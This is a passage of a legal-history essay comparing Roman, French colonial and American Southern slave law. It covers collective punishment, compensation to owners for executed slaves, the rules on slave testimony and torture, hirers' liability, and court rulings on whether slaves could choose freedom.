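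The jurist Gaius Cassius Longinus spoke for the executions. According to Tacitus, he argued that the killer could hardly have planned the murder, fetched a weapon and carried a light through the house without anyone noticing. He also argued that slaves would inform on each other if they knew they would die for staying silent. Cassius admitted that innocent people would die, but said the same was true when a general executed every tenth man of a beaten legion, and that the public benefit outweighed this. The Senate agreed. Nero lined the route with soldiers and had all four hundred slaves put to death, but he blocked a proposal to deport the household's freedmen.

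Cassius first argued that anyone who had known and kept silent shared the blame. He then argued that, guilty or not, the four hundred people would serve as a warning to others. This second argument worked only because those others could understand a warning.

Later rulings in the *Digest* do look at what each slave could have done, but they set a very high standard. In one case, a maid was in the room when someone killed her mistress, and the killer threatened to kill the maid too if she cried out. The emperor Hadrian ordered her execution because she could have shouted and had put her own safety first. He made no allowance for terror, which was part of Gaston's reason for excusing Will.

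### Who paid for the punishment?

The execution of Pedanius's four hundred slaves also cost his heirs a fortune. American legislators worried about such losses. Howard told Taney that Virginia and Maryland paid owners the full value of an executed slave, that some other states paid half or two-thirds, and that others paid nothing. Kentucky's 1852 statute, reprinted in Civil War Governors' *Acquainted with the Value of Slaves*, required the court to set the slave's value when it passed sentence. The treasury then paid the owner, even if the slave died in jail before the execution.

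Virginia began paying owners for executed slaves in 1705, and in 1723 it extended the payments to owners of slaves sentenced to be sold and sent away. The Library of Virginia's *Valuation of Slaves Sentenced to Death*, a list from about 1800, gives the values a court put on four condemned men. Jack Ditcher, a leader of a planned uprising near Richmond, was valued at 400 dollars. Lewis was valued at 110 pounds, Watt at 45 and King at 80, or about 367, 150 and 267 dollars at Virginia's rate of six shillings to the dollar. In another case, the legislature awarded 1,325 dollars for a man who had hanged himself before his execution.

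Higginbotham and Jacobs report that the historian Ulrich Phillips used the payment vouchers to count 1,418 condemned slaves, 91 of them women, mostly between the 1780s and 1864. Courts had convicted 346 of them of murder and 257 of burglary. If the average payment was only 400 dollars, Virginia spent more than half a million dollars on them. Virginia exiled many of the condemned instead of executing them. Between 1801 and 1865, it exiled at least 983 slaves, by Schwarz's count, and executed 454. Since the state sold the people it exiled, it presumably recovered some of the money.

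According to Howard, states that paid little or nothing hoped that owners would watch their slaves more closely if they stood to lose by a crime. Instead, he said, as soon as a slave committed a capital crime, the owner had him "run off to another state, and sold". Howard was arguing for compensation and gave no examples, so this is not strong evidence of how often it happened, but owners had a clear motive because selling the slave let them avoid the loss.

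Suppose a slave worth 900 has killed someone, and his owner could quickly sell him for 700 across the state line to a buyer who doesn't know about the killing. The table shows what the owner receives if the state executes the slave instead.

| Rule | Owner reported the crime | Someone else reported it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full payment (Virginia) | 900 | 900 |
| Two-thirds | 600 | 600 |
| Half | 450 | 450 |
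| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Code Noir, article 40 | 900 | 0 |

Only an owner who expects more than 700 in compensation has a financial reason to leave the slave where the sheriff can find him. Half or two-thirds of the slave's value is too little. Full payment is enough, but then the owner loses nothing by the execution and has no financial reason to prevent the crime. In this example, a state that paid 80 per cent, or 720, would remove the temptation to hide the slave, and the owner would still lose 180 by the execution. The right percentage would depend on the price owners could get elsewhere.

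The Code Noir dealt with hiding more directly. Under article 40, an owner was paid for an executed slave only if he had reported the slave himself and had not been an accomplice. Two leading inhabitants of the island valued the slave before the execution, and the royal intendant raised the money through a levy on every taxable slave in the colony, so owners paid in proportion to the number they held. In Kentucky the money came from the public treasury, to which people who owned no slaves also contributed.

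Full payment may also have affected how hard an owner fought for an accused slave. Battle spent $1,000 on Will's appeal, apparently because he thought Will was innocent of murder. Hairston had a financial reason to hire Howard. A Virginia court would probably have whipped Amy and sent her home, or paid him if it condemned her, but the federal government was going to take her for at least two years and owed him nothing.

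## Could a slave give evidence in court?

Whether an owner had to pay for a slave's wrongs or debts often depended on what the owner had ordered, known about or approved. In many cases the slave was the only other person who knew. Roman judges took evidence from slaves, usually under torture, but with a few exceptions they would not use it against the slave's own master. In most of the American South a slave could testify against another slave, even in a capital case, but not against a white person.

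### Torture at Rome

The Romans treated torture as the normal way to question a slave about a serious crime. The *Digest* has a title on it, much of which consists of emperors telling judges when to hold back. In Scott's translation, Augustus says in an edict that he does not want torture in every case, but thinks it "most effective for ascertaining the truth" when nothing else will prove an atrocious crime. Hadrian told judges to wait until they suspected the accused and lacked only the slaves' statements. Antoninus Pius allowed torture even in disputes about money, if there was no other way to find the truth.

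Other rulings dealt with how to conduct the questioning. Trajan told officials to ask who had committed a killing, not whether Lucius Titius had, because naming him would suggest the answer. Paul advised judges to start with the most timid or the youngest of several accused. Ulpian wrote that a judge should limit the torture so that the slave survived for acquittal or punishment. Some slaves died anyway. Papinian wrote that if a husband accused someone of adultery, had the accused's slaves tortured and then lost the case, the court put a value on the slaves who had died.

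Ulpian reports that the emperors had told judges neither to always trust evidence given under torture nor to always reject it. In Scott's translation, such evidence is "weak and dangerous, and inimical to the truth". Some people can bear so much pain that torture gets nothing out of them, while others can bear so little that they will say anything, and will accuse other people as well as themselves. If that is right, a statement under torture may reveal more about the witness's tolerance for pain than about the crime.

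Ulpian also quotes a letter from the emperors Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus about a slave who had falsely confessed to a killing because he was afraid of going back to his master. The governor, Voconius Saxa, condemned the slave and then had the men he had named as accomplices tortured. Their answers convinced Saxa that the confession was false. The emperors congratulated Saxa and told him to cancel the sentence and sell the slave, on condition that the slave never returned to his old master. The master would receive the sale price. The emperors evidently trusted what the supposed accomplices had said under torture, although Ulpian quotes the letter as a warning about confessions.

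### Slaves and their own masters

As a rule, a judge could not torture a slave for evidence against the slave's own master. Marcian adds that the judge could not even question the slave. The emperor Severus excluded any statement a slave had made against his master. When an accuser alleged that a master and his slaves had carried off gold and silver together, Hadrian ruled that nothing the slaves said could harm the master, even if they had said it without torture.

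Paul writes that nobody should believe a slave who comes forward to accuse his master, because masters' safety must not depend on what their slaves choose to do. This argument is about power and would hold even if every such slave told the truth. The rule was not there to protect the owner's investment either. When an accuser offered to deposit the full price of a slave so that the court could torture him for evidence against his master, the emperors refused. Paul also extended the protection to a former owner who had already sold the slave.

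Owners could not use the rule to silence other people's slaves. If the accused bought a witness after the investigation had begun, the judge could still torture the witness for evidence against his new master. A town's slaves could give evidence against its citizens, because no individual citizen owned them. Once a court had convicted a man, his slaves were no longer his, so judges could torture them for evidence against him.

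Courts made exceptions for matters that the state or the family badly wanted to uncover. In a case of treason against the emperor, judges could torture anyone, slave or free. They could also torture an accused adulterer's slaves, and an estate's slaves if someone had forged the will. A slave with several owners could not normally give evidence against any of them, but when one owner was accused of murdering another, Hadrian let the court question their slave, reasoning that the questioning was on behalf of the dead master. Slaves could even bring accusations against people who drove up the price of food. These exceptions suggest that courts saw some value in the evidence they normally excluded.

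Medieval lawmakers in Spain made a different exception. Under the heading of one law in *The Visigothic Code*, the law of the Visigothic kings, nobody should believe a slave unless he belongs to the Crown. A royal slave had no private master to help or harm by testifying, though his standing at court may have mattered as much. The later *Siete Partidas*, the law code of Alfonso X of Castile, drew on the *Digest*, and Panateri (2012) compares how the two treat torture.

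### The Athenian challenge

In Athens, several centuries before these jurists wrote, a litigant could use a slave's statement in court only after a formal challenge. One litigant would invite the other to hand over a slave for torture, or offer one of his own, and the two would agree on the question to ask. The owner normally gave the slave to his opponent, who beat the slave until he seemed to be telling the truth. The owner could object at any time and take the slave back.

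Historians disagree about whether Athenians ever tortured a slave for evidence after a litigant's challenge. *The theory and practice of torture in ancient Athenian courts* (Adamidis 2018) explains that the surviving courtroom speeches contain no direct evidence of it. A challenge could be useful even if the speaker expected a refusal, because he could then tell the jury that his opponent was afraid of what the slave would say. Roman law gave masters no such role. The jurist Paul wrote that a judge should not question a slave about his master even if the master offered him for torture.

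### The Code Noir and Virginia

Judges in the French Caribbean could hear a slave's testimony but could not treat it as evidence. *Why Judicial Testimony?* reports that under the Code Noir of 1685, such testimony served only as a memorandum to help the judges, who could not draw from it any "presumption, nor conjecture, nor corroborative proof". If a slave told a judge where a thief had buried some silver, the judge could presumably send someone to dig there and use the silver as evidence. If no silver was found, he had to disregard what the slave had said.

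This rule lasted about a year in Martinique. After local pressure, the authorities changed it in 1686, and *Why Judicial Testimony?* reports that slaves could again testify "as they used to" if there were no white witnesses or the crime involved only slaves. Louisiana's code of 1724 was also less strict than the original, but it barred slaves from testifying for or against their masters. French law already had the same rule for servants and their employers.

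Virginia's rules became stricter before they loosened. Higginbotham and Jacobs found that in 1624 the colony's court took sworn testimony at a white man's trial from John Phillip, a black man christened in England twelve years earlier. In 1705 the legislature barred all black people, slave or free, from testifying in any case. The act listed them with convicted Catholics, Indian servants and others "not being christians".

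The total ban made it hard to convict slaves. In 1723 the legislators, who were worried about conspiracies, let black people and Indians testify against slaves on trial for their lives, provided that independent evidence ("pregnant circumstances") supported what they said. The court had to warn each non-Christian witness to tell the truth. If the witness lied, the court could order, without a further trial, that he have both ears "nailed to the pillory, and cut off" and receive thirty-nine lashes at the common whipping post. White people who committed perjury faced a fine or prison, at least under a later act of 1789.

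Christian witnesses had more freedom under the 1723 act, but only until 1732. That year the legislators decided that nobody could rely on the testimony of black people and Indians, Christian or not, because of their "base and corrupt natures", and allowed it only in capital trials of slaves. Higginbotham and Jacobs point out how odd it was that the legislators thought such testimony too unreliable for the trial of a free person but good enough to execute a slave. Virginia also punished these witnesses more severely for lying than it punished white people, whom it thought more truthful.

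The legislators relaxed the rule in 1748 so that free black Christians could testify against one another. The historian Oliver Chitwood, whom Higginbotham and Jacobs cite, thought they did this to help creditors, because free black people had been escaping debts that nobody could prove in court. Virginia did not give black people an unrestricted right to testify until 1867.

North Carolina had also required "pregnant circumstances", under an act of 1741. In *State v. Ben* (1821), a white witness proved that someone had committed a burglary, but only a slave's testimony connected Ben with it. Ben's lawyer argued that this was not enough for a conviction. After 1741, however, the legislature had given slaves trials under the same rules as free people. The Supreme Court of North Carolina held that a jury could therefore convict a slave, like a free man, on the word of one credible witness.

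Ben lost a protection because the legislature had made slaves' trials more equal. The trials were still not fully equal, because the jury could not have heard the witness if Ben had been white.

### Slaves' words in other people's mouths

Even if a slave could not testify, a witness might repeat in court what the slave had said. The jury that convicted Celia heard her account of the killing from the men who had questioned her, one of whom had threatened her. Common-law judges admitted confessions because people seldom admit to crimes they haven't committed, but excluded confessions obtained by threats or promises.

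It was hard to tell whether a slave had confessed freely to a master who could whip him for keeping silent. One Southern appeal court admitted such confessions anyway. Its judges argued that a slave who did not confess to his master would probably not confess to anyone. They also argued that if courts refused this evidence, many crimes would go unpunished and white people would be more likely to punish slaves outside the law. These arguments explain why the court needed the evidence, but they don't show that it was reliable. Saxa's slave had confessed to a killing to get away from his master, and another slave might confess because his master wanted him to.

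Courts also heard slaves' statements through doctors. When a buyer sued over a slave who turned out to be sick, the slave could not testify about the sale, but a doctor could often repeat what the slave had told him about the pain, because common-law judges accepted a patient's complaints as evidence of the illness. The slave's statements could therefore affect who won the lawsuit.

Judges excluded some statements made by slaves. In *Phillips v. Towler's Administrators*, a Missouri case of 1856, Judge Leonard held that the trial court should not have admitted a slave's confessions. He called them "mere second-hand evidence" and said the court would have had to exclude such statements from even the most trustworthy person, because a witness must swear to what he knows himself. The lawsuit was between Phillips and the administrators of Towler's estate, so the slave was not on trial. Courts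 could use a confession to convict the slave who made it much more easily than they could use it against someone else.

### The order nobody could prove

Suppose an owner tells his slave to burn down a neighbour's barn, and nobody else hears. The barn was worth 1,500 and the slave is worth 900. The table shows what the neighbour can make the owner pay.

| Place | If he can prove the order | If he cannot |
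|---|---:|---:|
| Rome | 1,500 | 900, by surrender of the slave |
| Louisiana | 1,500 | 900, by surrender of the slave |
| Most common-law states | 1,500 | 0 |

The slave knows about the order but cannot testify to it against his master. An owner who gives such orders in private therefore saves 600 in Rome or Louisiana and 1,500 in most of the South. In Virginia, the owner might not lose the slave's value either. If the court hanged the slave for arson, the treasury would pay the owner 900, and no one would have a reason to object without proof of the order.

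A second slave who overheard the conversation could testify against the man who lit the fire, but not against the owner who sent him, so she would not help the neighbour. The first slave's confession could not be used against the owner either. Roman judges had faced this problem when slaves they tortured as accomplices named their masters. Trajan had let the judge decide how to treat such statements, but Ulpian says that later emperors no longer allowed them to count against the master.

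Taney worried about this gap when he pictured a criminal training a slave to rob the mail. Other evidence of an order could narrow it. A white overseer might hear the order, or the owner might put it in a letter. In *Parham v. Blackwelder* the stolen wood ended up in the owner's yard, and Gore's years of dealing with tanners proved that his slaves had carried his instructions.

Those traces were much more likely in business than in crime. A merchant who doubted a slave's authority could refuse to deal until he had seen the owner's letter, but the neighbour whose barn was burned down had no chance to ask for a document beforehand.

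### Reasons for silence

Virginia's first reason for excluding black witnesses was that people who were not Christians could not swear an oath to tell the truth. Even if that reason was sound in 1705, it cannot explain the act of 1732, which excluded Christians too.

A better reason is that a slave had too much at stake in his master's case. He might lie to help a master he depended on or to ruin one he hated, and he had good reason to fear what his master would do to him afterward. The French rule about servants rested on a similar worry. This is a reason to doubt a slave's evidence about his master, or about someone his master wanted to protect, but it does not explain why a slave could not testify against a white stranger. It also applies when a slave testified against another slave, since the witness's master might want a conviction, yet courts heard that evidence.

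None of this applies to a free black witness, who had no master. Yet Virginia's rule probably saved a white man from a murder conviction in 1806. George Wythe, a signer of the Declaration of Independence, died of poison, as did Michael Brown, one of his freed servants. The suspect was Wythe's grandnephew, George Wythe Sweeney, who had gambling debts, had forged six of Wythe's cheques and stood to inherit under his will. Investigators found papers blotted with arsenic in Sweeney's room. According to Higginbotham and Jacobs, the jury acquitted him mainly because the most damaging evidence came from black people and the law barred its use against a white man.

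Here the rule protected a white defendant from black witnesses, even though this made it harder to find out who had killed one of Virginia's most respected lawyers. Neither the oath nor a master's influence explains this racial function. But a witness's status as a slave also mattered, apart from the defendant's race. Fourth Generation Inclusive's *A slave is not a competent witness against a free negro?* reprints the report of *Cox v. Dove* (1796), in which North Carolina judges would not let a slave testify in a trespass suit against a free black man. Judge Williams said he had never heard anyone ask to admit such testimony.

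Slaveholders sometimes found the exclusion inconvenient too. When slaves gambled with poor white men, prosecutors often had no witness they could use against the white players. Louisiana accepted free black witnesses in cases involving white people, and a few other places did so in part. In Delaware, the great majority of black people were free by the mid-nineteenth century. A 1799 law there let free black people testify against white people in criminal cases, but only if no competent white witness had been present at the crime or any who had been there had died or left the state.

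In *State v. Whitaker* (1840), three white men were accused of kidnapping William Clarkson, a free black boy. Their lawyers argued that Clarkson could not testify because a white man, their accomplice David Walton, had been present and was available as a witness. The judge let Clarkson testify, partly because the defence's reading of the law would have encouraged kidnappers to bring a white partner along to keep their victims from testifying. Under an exception in the 1799 law, however, a black witness could never testify that a white man was the father of an illegitimate child.

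## When did the law give effect to a slave's own choices?

The steamboat *Teche* caught fire on the Mississippi below Natchez, and its passengers, including several slaves travelling with their owner's agent, escaped to the shore. Another steamboat, the *Washington*, sent its yawl to fetch them, but the yawl overturned and four of the slaves drowned. According to their owner, Boyce, the yawl overturned because the crew set the *Washington* in motion as it approached. He sued the *Washington*'s owners for the value of the four people.

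An owner who sued a carrier for the loss of his slaves had to prove more if the court treated them as passengers rather than cargo. A carrier had to pay for lost goods unless the cause was an inevitable accident, but it was liable for passengers only if it had been negligent. In *Boyce v. Anderson* (1829), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the passenger rule. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote, "A slave has volition, and has feelings which cannot be entirely disregarded." He reasoned that a carrier could not stow a slave away like a package, and that a slave who was free to move about might escape. Because the carrier had less control over a slave than over goods, he thought it should be liable for less. If a boat's crew had acted purely out of humanity, without expecting payment, the boat's owners were liable only for gross neglect.

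Marshall's point about control makes sense for a slave who jumps overboard, but these four drowned because their boat turned over, and a bale of goods would have been lost too. His remark that stowing slaves like packages might endanger their lives is a better argument, because a carrier who had to pay for every loss would be tempted to lock them up. The court's recognition that slaves had volition made it harder for their owner to collect damages.

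### Hired slaves who took risks

Hirers also argued that a slave's own choice excused them from liability. In Georgia, Charles Campbell hired a man named London from his owner, Gorman, as a boat hand for fifteen dollars a month. In May 1852 the captain and the white hands were clearing logs from a river so their steamer could pass. Slaves hired as boat hands did not usually do this work, but one witness said London went into the water of his own accord and spent half an hour cutting a log in the captain's presence. The captain called him away only when the log was about to give way. London jumped onto another log, which floated off with him, and he drowned while trying to recover his hat.

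In *Gorman v. Campbell* (1853), the trial judge told the jury that Campbell was not liable for the death of London, a hired slave, if London had acted of his own free will against the captain's orders, because a boat's officers did not have to keep a slave in chains. The jury found for Campbell, but Judge Joseph Henry Lumpkin of the Supreme Court of Georgia ordered a new trial. He reasoned that a captain who watches for half an hour without objecting has given permission, and that a hirer who lets a slave do more dangerous work than the owner agreed to must pay if the slave dies, even if the slave's own voluntary act caused the death. Lumpkin added that a hirer had a duty to protect a slave from danger by force, "even to chains, if necessary".

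Lumpkin justified this rule by calling slaves "incapable of self-preservation". That hardly describes London, who had jumped to the second log to save himself and was, according to witnesses, an expert swimmer. Lumpkin's better reason was that damages would give hirers an interest in keeping slaves alive, though the rule also gave cautious hirers a reason to chain them.

Virginia's judges reached a similar result in *Harvey v. Skipwith* (1863). Robert Harvey, a railroad contractor, hired a man named Jefferson for 1853 at 140 dollars, on the understanding, which Mary Skipwith had insisted on, that he would not work with explosives. Skipwith held Jefferson for her lifetime, and her son testified that the slaves had complained to him about being used for blasting the year before. Harvey's overseer still sometimes sent slaves to fetch the powder keg, and in May an explosion blinded Jefferson.

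Harvey wanted the jury to consider whether Jefferson had lingered near the blast against orders. Judge Daniel held that this made no difference, because a hirer who put a slave to dangerous work in breach of the contract had to pay even if the slave's disobedience was the immediate cause of the injury. The court upheld a verdict of 520 dollars for the relatives who were due to own Jefferson after Mrs Skipwith's death. The slaves' complaint had affected the outcome, but only because their owner had made it a term of her contract with Harvey.

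North Carolina's judges were more willing to make an owner bear the loss from his slave's actions. In *Slocumb v. Washington*, railroad contractors had hired three slaves on condition that they not work below Bear Creek, but took them there. One witness said the owner later agreed to this. The men slept with about twenty others in a pine-pole cabin that had no chimney, no door and large gaps in the walls. During heavy snow in January 1857, the manager refused to let the three leave. They left anyway to walk to their master's home in another county, and got frostbite.

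Thomas Ruffin held that, even if the contractors had broken the agreement, the owner could recover only nominal damages. The frostbite was the men's "own act and fault", as it would have been for free labourers, and the slaves who stayed in the cabin were unharmed. In Virginia, by contrast, Harvey's breach had made Jefferson's disobedience irrelevant. One difference between the cases is that Jefferson was hurt by the danger his contract excluded, whereas it could have snowed on either side of Bear Creek.

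In *Woodhouse v. McRae* (1857), the same court held that a hirer was not liable for the loss of a slave who disappeared. McRae had allowed the hired man to travel alone to visit his sick master, seventy or eighty miles away. The man went to Norfolk, Virginia, instead, and nobody heard of him again. Judge Battle thought a prudent owner would have let him go too, because a slave was "an intelligent being" and not one in a hundred would use such a visit to escape. The court excused McRae because it thought he could reasonably expect the man to choose to remain a slave.

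Battle cited *Heathcock v. Pennington* (1850), which shows how far this reasoning could go. Finkelman's *Northern Labor Law and Southern Slave Law* describes how a slave of ten or eleven had to drive a horse at a gold mine through a January night without an overcoat. Shortly before dawn, drowsy, he fell into the pit and died. The North Carolina court blamed the child's negligence and held that the hirer owed nothing.

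In *Young v. Thompson* (1844), the Mississippi court also refused to make a hirer pay for a runaway slave unless the hirer's own act or neglect had caused the loss. The hirer might still owe the rent. Under *Wilder v. Richardson* (South Carolina, 1838), he owed it for the whole term unless the slave died or the owner was at fault. If both rules applied and a slave ran away in March, the owner bore the loss of the slave's value, while the hirer still owed rent for the nine months of labour he had lost.

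### Accidents caused by other workers

On railroads and steamboats, the person who injured a hired slave was often another worker. From the late 1830s, English and American courts applied the fellow-servant rule, under which an employer was not liable to one worker for another's negligence if he had taken reasonable care to hire competent people. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts gave the best-known American defence of the rule in *Farwell v. Boston and Worcester Railroad* (1842), in which an engineer had lost his hand because of a switchman's mistake. As Finkelman explains, Shaw argued that workers could watch one another, report carelessness and leave if the employer did nothing, and that higher wages already paid them for the danger.

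In *Scudder v. Woodbridge* (1846), the Supreme Court of Georgia had to decide whether the fellow-servant rule applied to slaves. An enslaved carpenter named Ned, hired for a voyage from Savannah to St. Mary's, got caught in the boat's water-wheel while helping to get it moving, and drowned. The jury blamed the officers and awarded his owner 500 dollars. Judge Lumpkin upheld the award. He accepted the rule but limited it to "free white agents". He wrote that Ned would have received "prompt correction" if he had refused the order that killed him. A slave who criticised a white officer would be punished for impertinence, and he could not testify about the officer's mistakes or quit.

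Ruffin disagreed in *Ponton v. Wilmington & Weldon Railroad* (1858). Someone had left a switch in the wrong position, and a passenger train hit a freight train and killed its brakeman, a hired slave. The owner's lawyer argued that a hired slave, unlike a free man, could not choose his terms or leave a dangerous job. Ruffin replied that this might matter if the slave were going to receive the money, but it would go to the owner, who could have written a term into the contract making the railroad pay for any accident. Ruffin thought it would be strange if an owner could recover damages when the brakeman, had he been free, could not.

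Ruffin also wrote that Southern courts had disregarded or not noticed the distinction between slaves and free workers, and he listed Georgia among the states that followed the rule. But Lumpkin had drawn that distinction twelve years earlier. Most Southern judges who considered the question sided with Lumpkin, and Finkelman treats North Carolina as the exception. In Kentucky, for example, a slave named Henry lost a leg when an engineer drove too fast. Judge Crenshaw refused to apply the rule to him because a slave could not "with impunity" remind a white co-worker of his duties.

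The two rules differ in how much care they encourage. Suppose a railroad hires a slave worth $900 for a year, and careless co-workers create a 4 per cent chance that he will be killed, an expected loss of $36. Spending $10 on closer supervision of the switches would halve the risk and reduce the expected loss by $18. In Georgia the railroad would have to pay for the slave's death, so it would spend the $10. In North Carolina the owner bears the loss, so the railroad gains from spending the $10 only if the owner notices the better supervision and accepts a lower rent. Lumpkin doubted that an owner could know much about the machinery or the people his slave worked with.

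Ruffin answered that the owner could make the railroad liable by contract. This argument is more convincing for slave owners than for Northern labourers. Finkelman points out that few labourers could bargain with a railroad, while slave owners often had the social standing to do so and could hire their slaves out elsewhere. But if the owner did not negotiate this, the enslaved brakeman, who had no say in the contract, bore the extra danger.

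### Freedom, if they wanted it

In all these disputes a court could take account of what a slave had done without changing his status. In a will written in November 1835, John L. Poindexter of Virginia tried to make slaves' status depend on their own choice. He left them to his wife for her lifetime and directed that at her death they should "have their choice of being emancipated or sold publicly". If they chose freedom, his executors were to hire them out until they had earned their passage to a country where they could be free. If they chose sale, his sister and other relatives would share the proceeds.

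The trial court declared the slaves free, but the Supreme Court of Virginia reversed that judgment by three votes to two in *Bailey v. Poindexter's Executor* (1858). Judge Daniel, who later wrote the opinion about Jefferson, reasoned that the court could not simply free them all, because Poindexter had intended their freedom to depend on their choosing it. Daniel concluded that they could not legally make that choice unless a statute allowed it. Slaves had no civil rights and could not make contracts, and a slave who had paid his master an agreed price for freedom could not enforce the bargain. Daniel held that no master could give slaves an "uncontrollable and irrevocable power" over their own status while they were still slaves, as Poindexter had tried to do.

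Daniel had to distinguish an earlier case, *Osborne v. Taylor*, in which the will freed the slaves and then let them choose a limited form of slavery instead. The court had struck out the choice and left them free. So slaves went free under a will that let them decline freedom, but not under one that required them to choose it. Daniel also admitted that Poindexter could have asked his slaves during his lifetime whether they wanted to be free, and then freed those who said yes. Because he left the choice until after his wife's death, he lost the power to free any of them.

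Judge Moncure dissented, and Judge Samuels agreed with him. Moncure accepted that slaves generally had no civil capacity but denied that they needed any to answer a question. In his view, the master's will freed them, and their answer was only the condition on which it took effect. A master could make freedom depend on his wife's dying childless, or on something capricious, and Moncure saw no reason he could not make it depend on the slave's consent. Moncure also rejected Daniel's fear that the choice created a status halfway between slavery and freedom, because a slave who accepted freedom became free at that instant.

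*Williams v. Ash* supports this argument. A Maryland woman had left slaves to her nephew on condition that they would be free if he sold them or took them out of the state. He sold James Ash, and the trial court told the jury that the sale had made Ash free. If a nephew's decision to sell could free a slave, it is hard to see why the slave's own decision could not. As Moncure pointed out, Virginia even let free black people choose to become slaves, so its law did give effect to a choice between freedom and slavery when a free person chose slavery.

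The two judges also disagreed about precedent. In *Elder v. Elder* (1833), the same court had upheld a will that freed slaves if they were willing to go to Liberia. Commissioners had questioned each of them privately, and all but one agreed to go. Daniel discounted *Elder* because apparently nobody had argued that slaves lacked the capacity to choose. Moncure thought four able judges had decided the point, and that people had been writing their wills accordingly for 25 years. Poindexter had written his will two or three years after *Elder*, and Moncure suggested that without that case he might have freed his slaves outright.

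Daniel's best practical objection was that some slaves were small children or insane, and the legislature had provided no way for them to choose. Moncure admitted it was hard to say who should choose for a child. But that difficulty is a reason to find someone to decide for the child, and *Elder* had already shown that a court could ask the adults.

### "Incurably" incapable

Alabama's judges took Daniel's reasoning further in *Creswell's Executor v. Walker* (1861). The will directed the executor to take the slaves to a free state or to Liberia, "as the said slaves may prefer". The slaves' lawyers argued that the will freed them and merely added an option to remain slaves, which the court should strike out, as in *Osborne*, leaving them free. Judge R. W. Walker avoided this argument by relying on the choice of destination. He reasoned that the executor could not carry out the will until the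 slaves had chosen where to go, and that they had no legal capacity to choose, so the whole arrangement was void.

Walker conceded that courts in six other Southern states had treated such wills as valid, though he said that only a Georgia case had directly considered the slaves' capacity. Thomas Cobb, a Georgia lawyer who had written a treatise on slavery, thought that a law which punished slaves for crimes could not also treat them as having no will. Walker replied that slaves were persons for crimes and things for civil acts. He wrote that they had "intellect, conscience, and will" but were "incurably" incapable of a civil act while they remained slaves.

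This restates the rule Cobb had criticised but doesn't justify it. Walker's main reason for the civil half was that a slave's choice would take property from other people. But those people could claim the slaves only because the owner had died, and the owner had wanted the slaves to go free. Moncure had made this point about Poindexter's relatives, who could hardly complain that Poindexter had left them slaves only on condition that the slaves preferred to stay slaves.

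### Suing for freedom

The slaves whom Daniel declared incapable of choosing had their own lawyers in his court. A slave could sue for freedom, though not over a debt or a beating. According to Higginbotham and Kopytoff, the right to sue for freedom and some protections in criminal trials were the only rights that Virginia law gave slaves. Moncure writes that this right let a slave whose master had freed him by will ask a court to accept the will as genuine, appeal if it refused, and sue without paying the usual costs.

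Judges reconciled this with the slave's general incapacity by treating the owner as the source of the freedom. The claimant was asking the court to recognise what his owner had already done, not to enforce a bargain of his own. In *Jincey v. Winfield's Administrator*, the Virginia judges held that slaves freed by a will did not need the executor's consent, although someone inheriting goods might. They quoted an earlier opinion that emancipation is "the exoneration of a human being" from bonds the law had imposed, and not strictly a gift of property.

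Courts kept the exception narrow. Higginbotham and Kopytoff note that a person who won a suit for freedom in Virginia could not collect damages for having been illegally enslaved. In *Dawson v. Dawson's Executor*, which Moncure also cites, slaves had twelve months to choose between freedom and sale, and meanwhile their master's land was to support them. The court held that until they chose, they could claim only their maintenance, not the rest of the profits. Virginia's judges had therefore already let slaves choose freedom without giving them any other civil power.

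Moncure reasoned that a slave who had the power to receive freedom also had the power to choose it, just as he had the right to sue. Daniel never explained why a slave could hire a lawyer, prove a will and appeal, but could not choose freedom.

### Buying freedom at Rome

A Roman slave could not make a binding contract with his master. His peculium, the money and property he was allowed to manage, already belonged to the master, so a slave who used it to buy his freedom was paying the master with the master's own money. Many masters agreed to sell slaves their freedom anyway, because the prospect of freedom encouraged a slave to work hard and the price helped pay for a replacement. A master could still break the agreement, as Pedanius Secundus may have done before his slave killed him.

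Roman law did protect some of these arrangements. An owner could provide in his will that a slave would be free on paying the heir a fixed sum, and the slave could pay it out of his peculium. Freedom then depended on something the slave himself did, which Daniel and Walker thought impossible. A slave could also give money to a third person to buy and free him. Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus ruled that if the buyer then refused to free him, the slave could go to the city prefect or a provincial governor, who could enforce the agreement.

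When a Roman citizen freed a slave in the proper form, the slave became a citizen too if he met the conditions Gaius describes. He still owed his former master respect and often some work, and he could not hold high office, though that bar did not apply to his freeborn children. In Virginia, by contrast, anyone freed after 1806 had to leave the state within twelve months or lose their freedom, which is why Poindexter's will provided for the cost of the journey.

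## Did the courts' inconsistent rulings follow a pattern?

In Virginia in the late 1850s, a slave could do business for his owner, go to prison for stealing a letter and sue for his freedom. But if his owner's will offered him a choice between freedom and sale, he could not choose freedom. Historians disagree about whether any principle connected rulings like these.

### A contradiction, or owners' interests?

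In *The Peculiar Institution* (1956), Kenneth Stampp wrote that there was "no way to resolve the contradiction" in the idea of human property, and that judges and legislators often seemed erratic as a result. In *Toward a Solution of the Slave Law Dilemma* (1984), Fede notes that Stampp still concluded that a slave was legally "less a person than a thing".

If knowing who stood to gain from a ruling helps predict it, the rulings were not simply erratic. On some questions, judges were very consistent. Virginia's courts always refused to enforce a bargain a slave had made for himself. In *Sawney v. Carter* (1828), Sawney said Carter had agreed to free him once he repaid his purchase price, and there was some evidence that Carter had received a wagon and three horses from him. The court held that it could not enforce such an agreement even if Sawney proved it.

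Higginbotham and Kopytoff think Virginia's judges recognised a slave's humanity when this helped the owner, or at least did him no harm, and ignored it when it would have limited the owner's rights. They take this principle from *Allen v. Freeland* (1825), in which the court's president said that slaves were entitled to the court's humanity "when it can be exercised without invading the rights of property".

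Their best example is *Summers v. Bean* (1856). A widow had sold her lifetime interest in her late husband's slaves and then tried to cancel the sale. When a seller broke a contract, courts normally awarded the buyer money, and ordered delivery only of things that money could not replace, such as land. In 1749 the English judge Lord Hardwicke had refused to order the delivery of slaves because, unlike a finely engraved cherry-stone, they could be replaced by others that would do as well. Judge Moncure, who later dissented in the case of Poindexter's slaves, objected that Hardwicke had failed to see slaves as human beings. He said buyers generally chose slaves for their moral and intellectual qualities, so money was not enough. Moncure's recognition of the slaves as individuals thus strengthened the buyer's claim to own them, and the court made the widow complete the sale.

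Andrew Fede went further in *People Without Rights* (1992), arguing that slaves were property without any rights, and that lawmakers treated them as people mostly to impose extra duties and disabilities on them. This made it possible, for example, to hang a slave for arson. Wedgwood (1993), in *The South Condemning Itself*, a critical review of the book, reports that Fede saw judges' talk of slaves' humanity as rhetoric that made white power look legitimate. If Fede was right, the law should have treated slaves as people mainly in prosecutions and police rules, and rarely to their benefit.

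### Habits of reasoning and efficient rules

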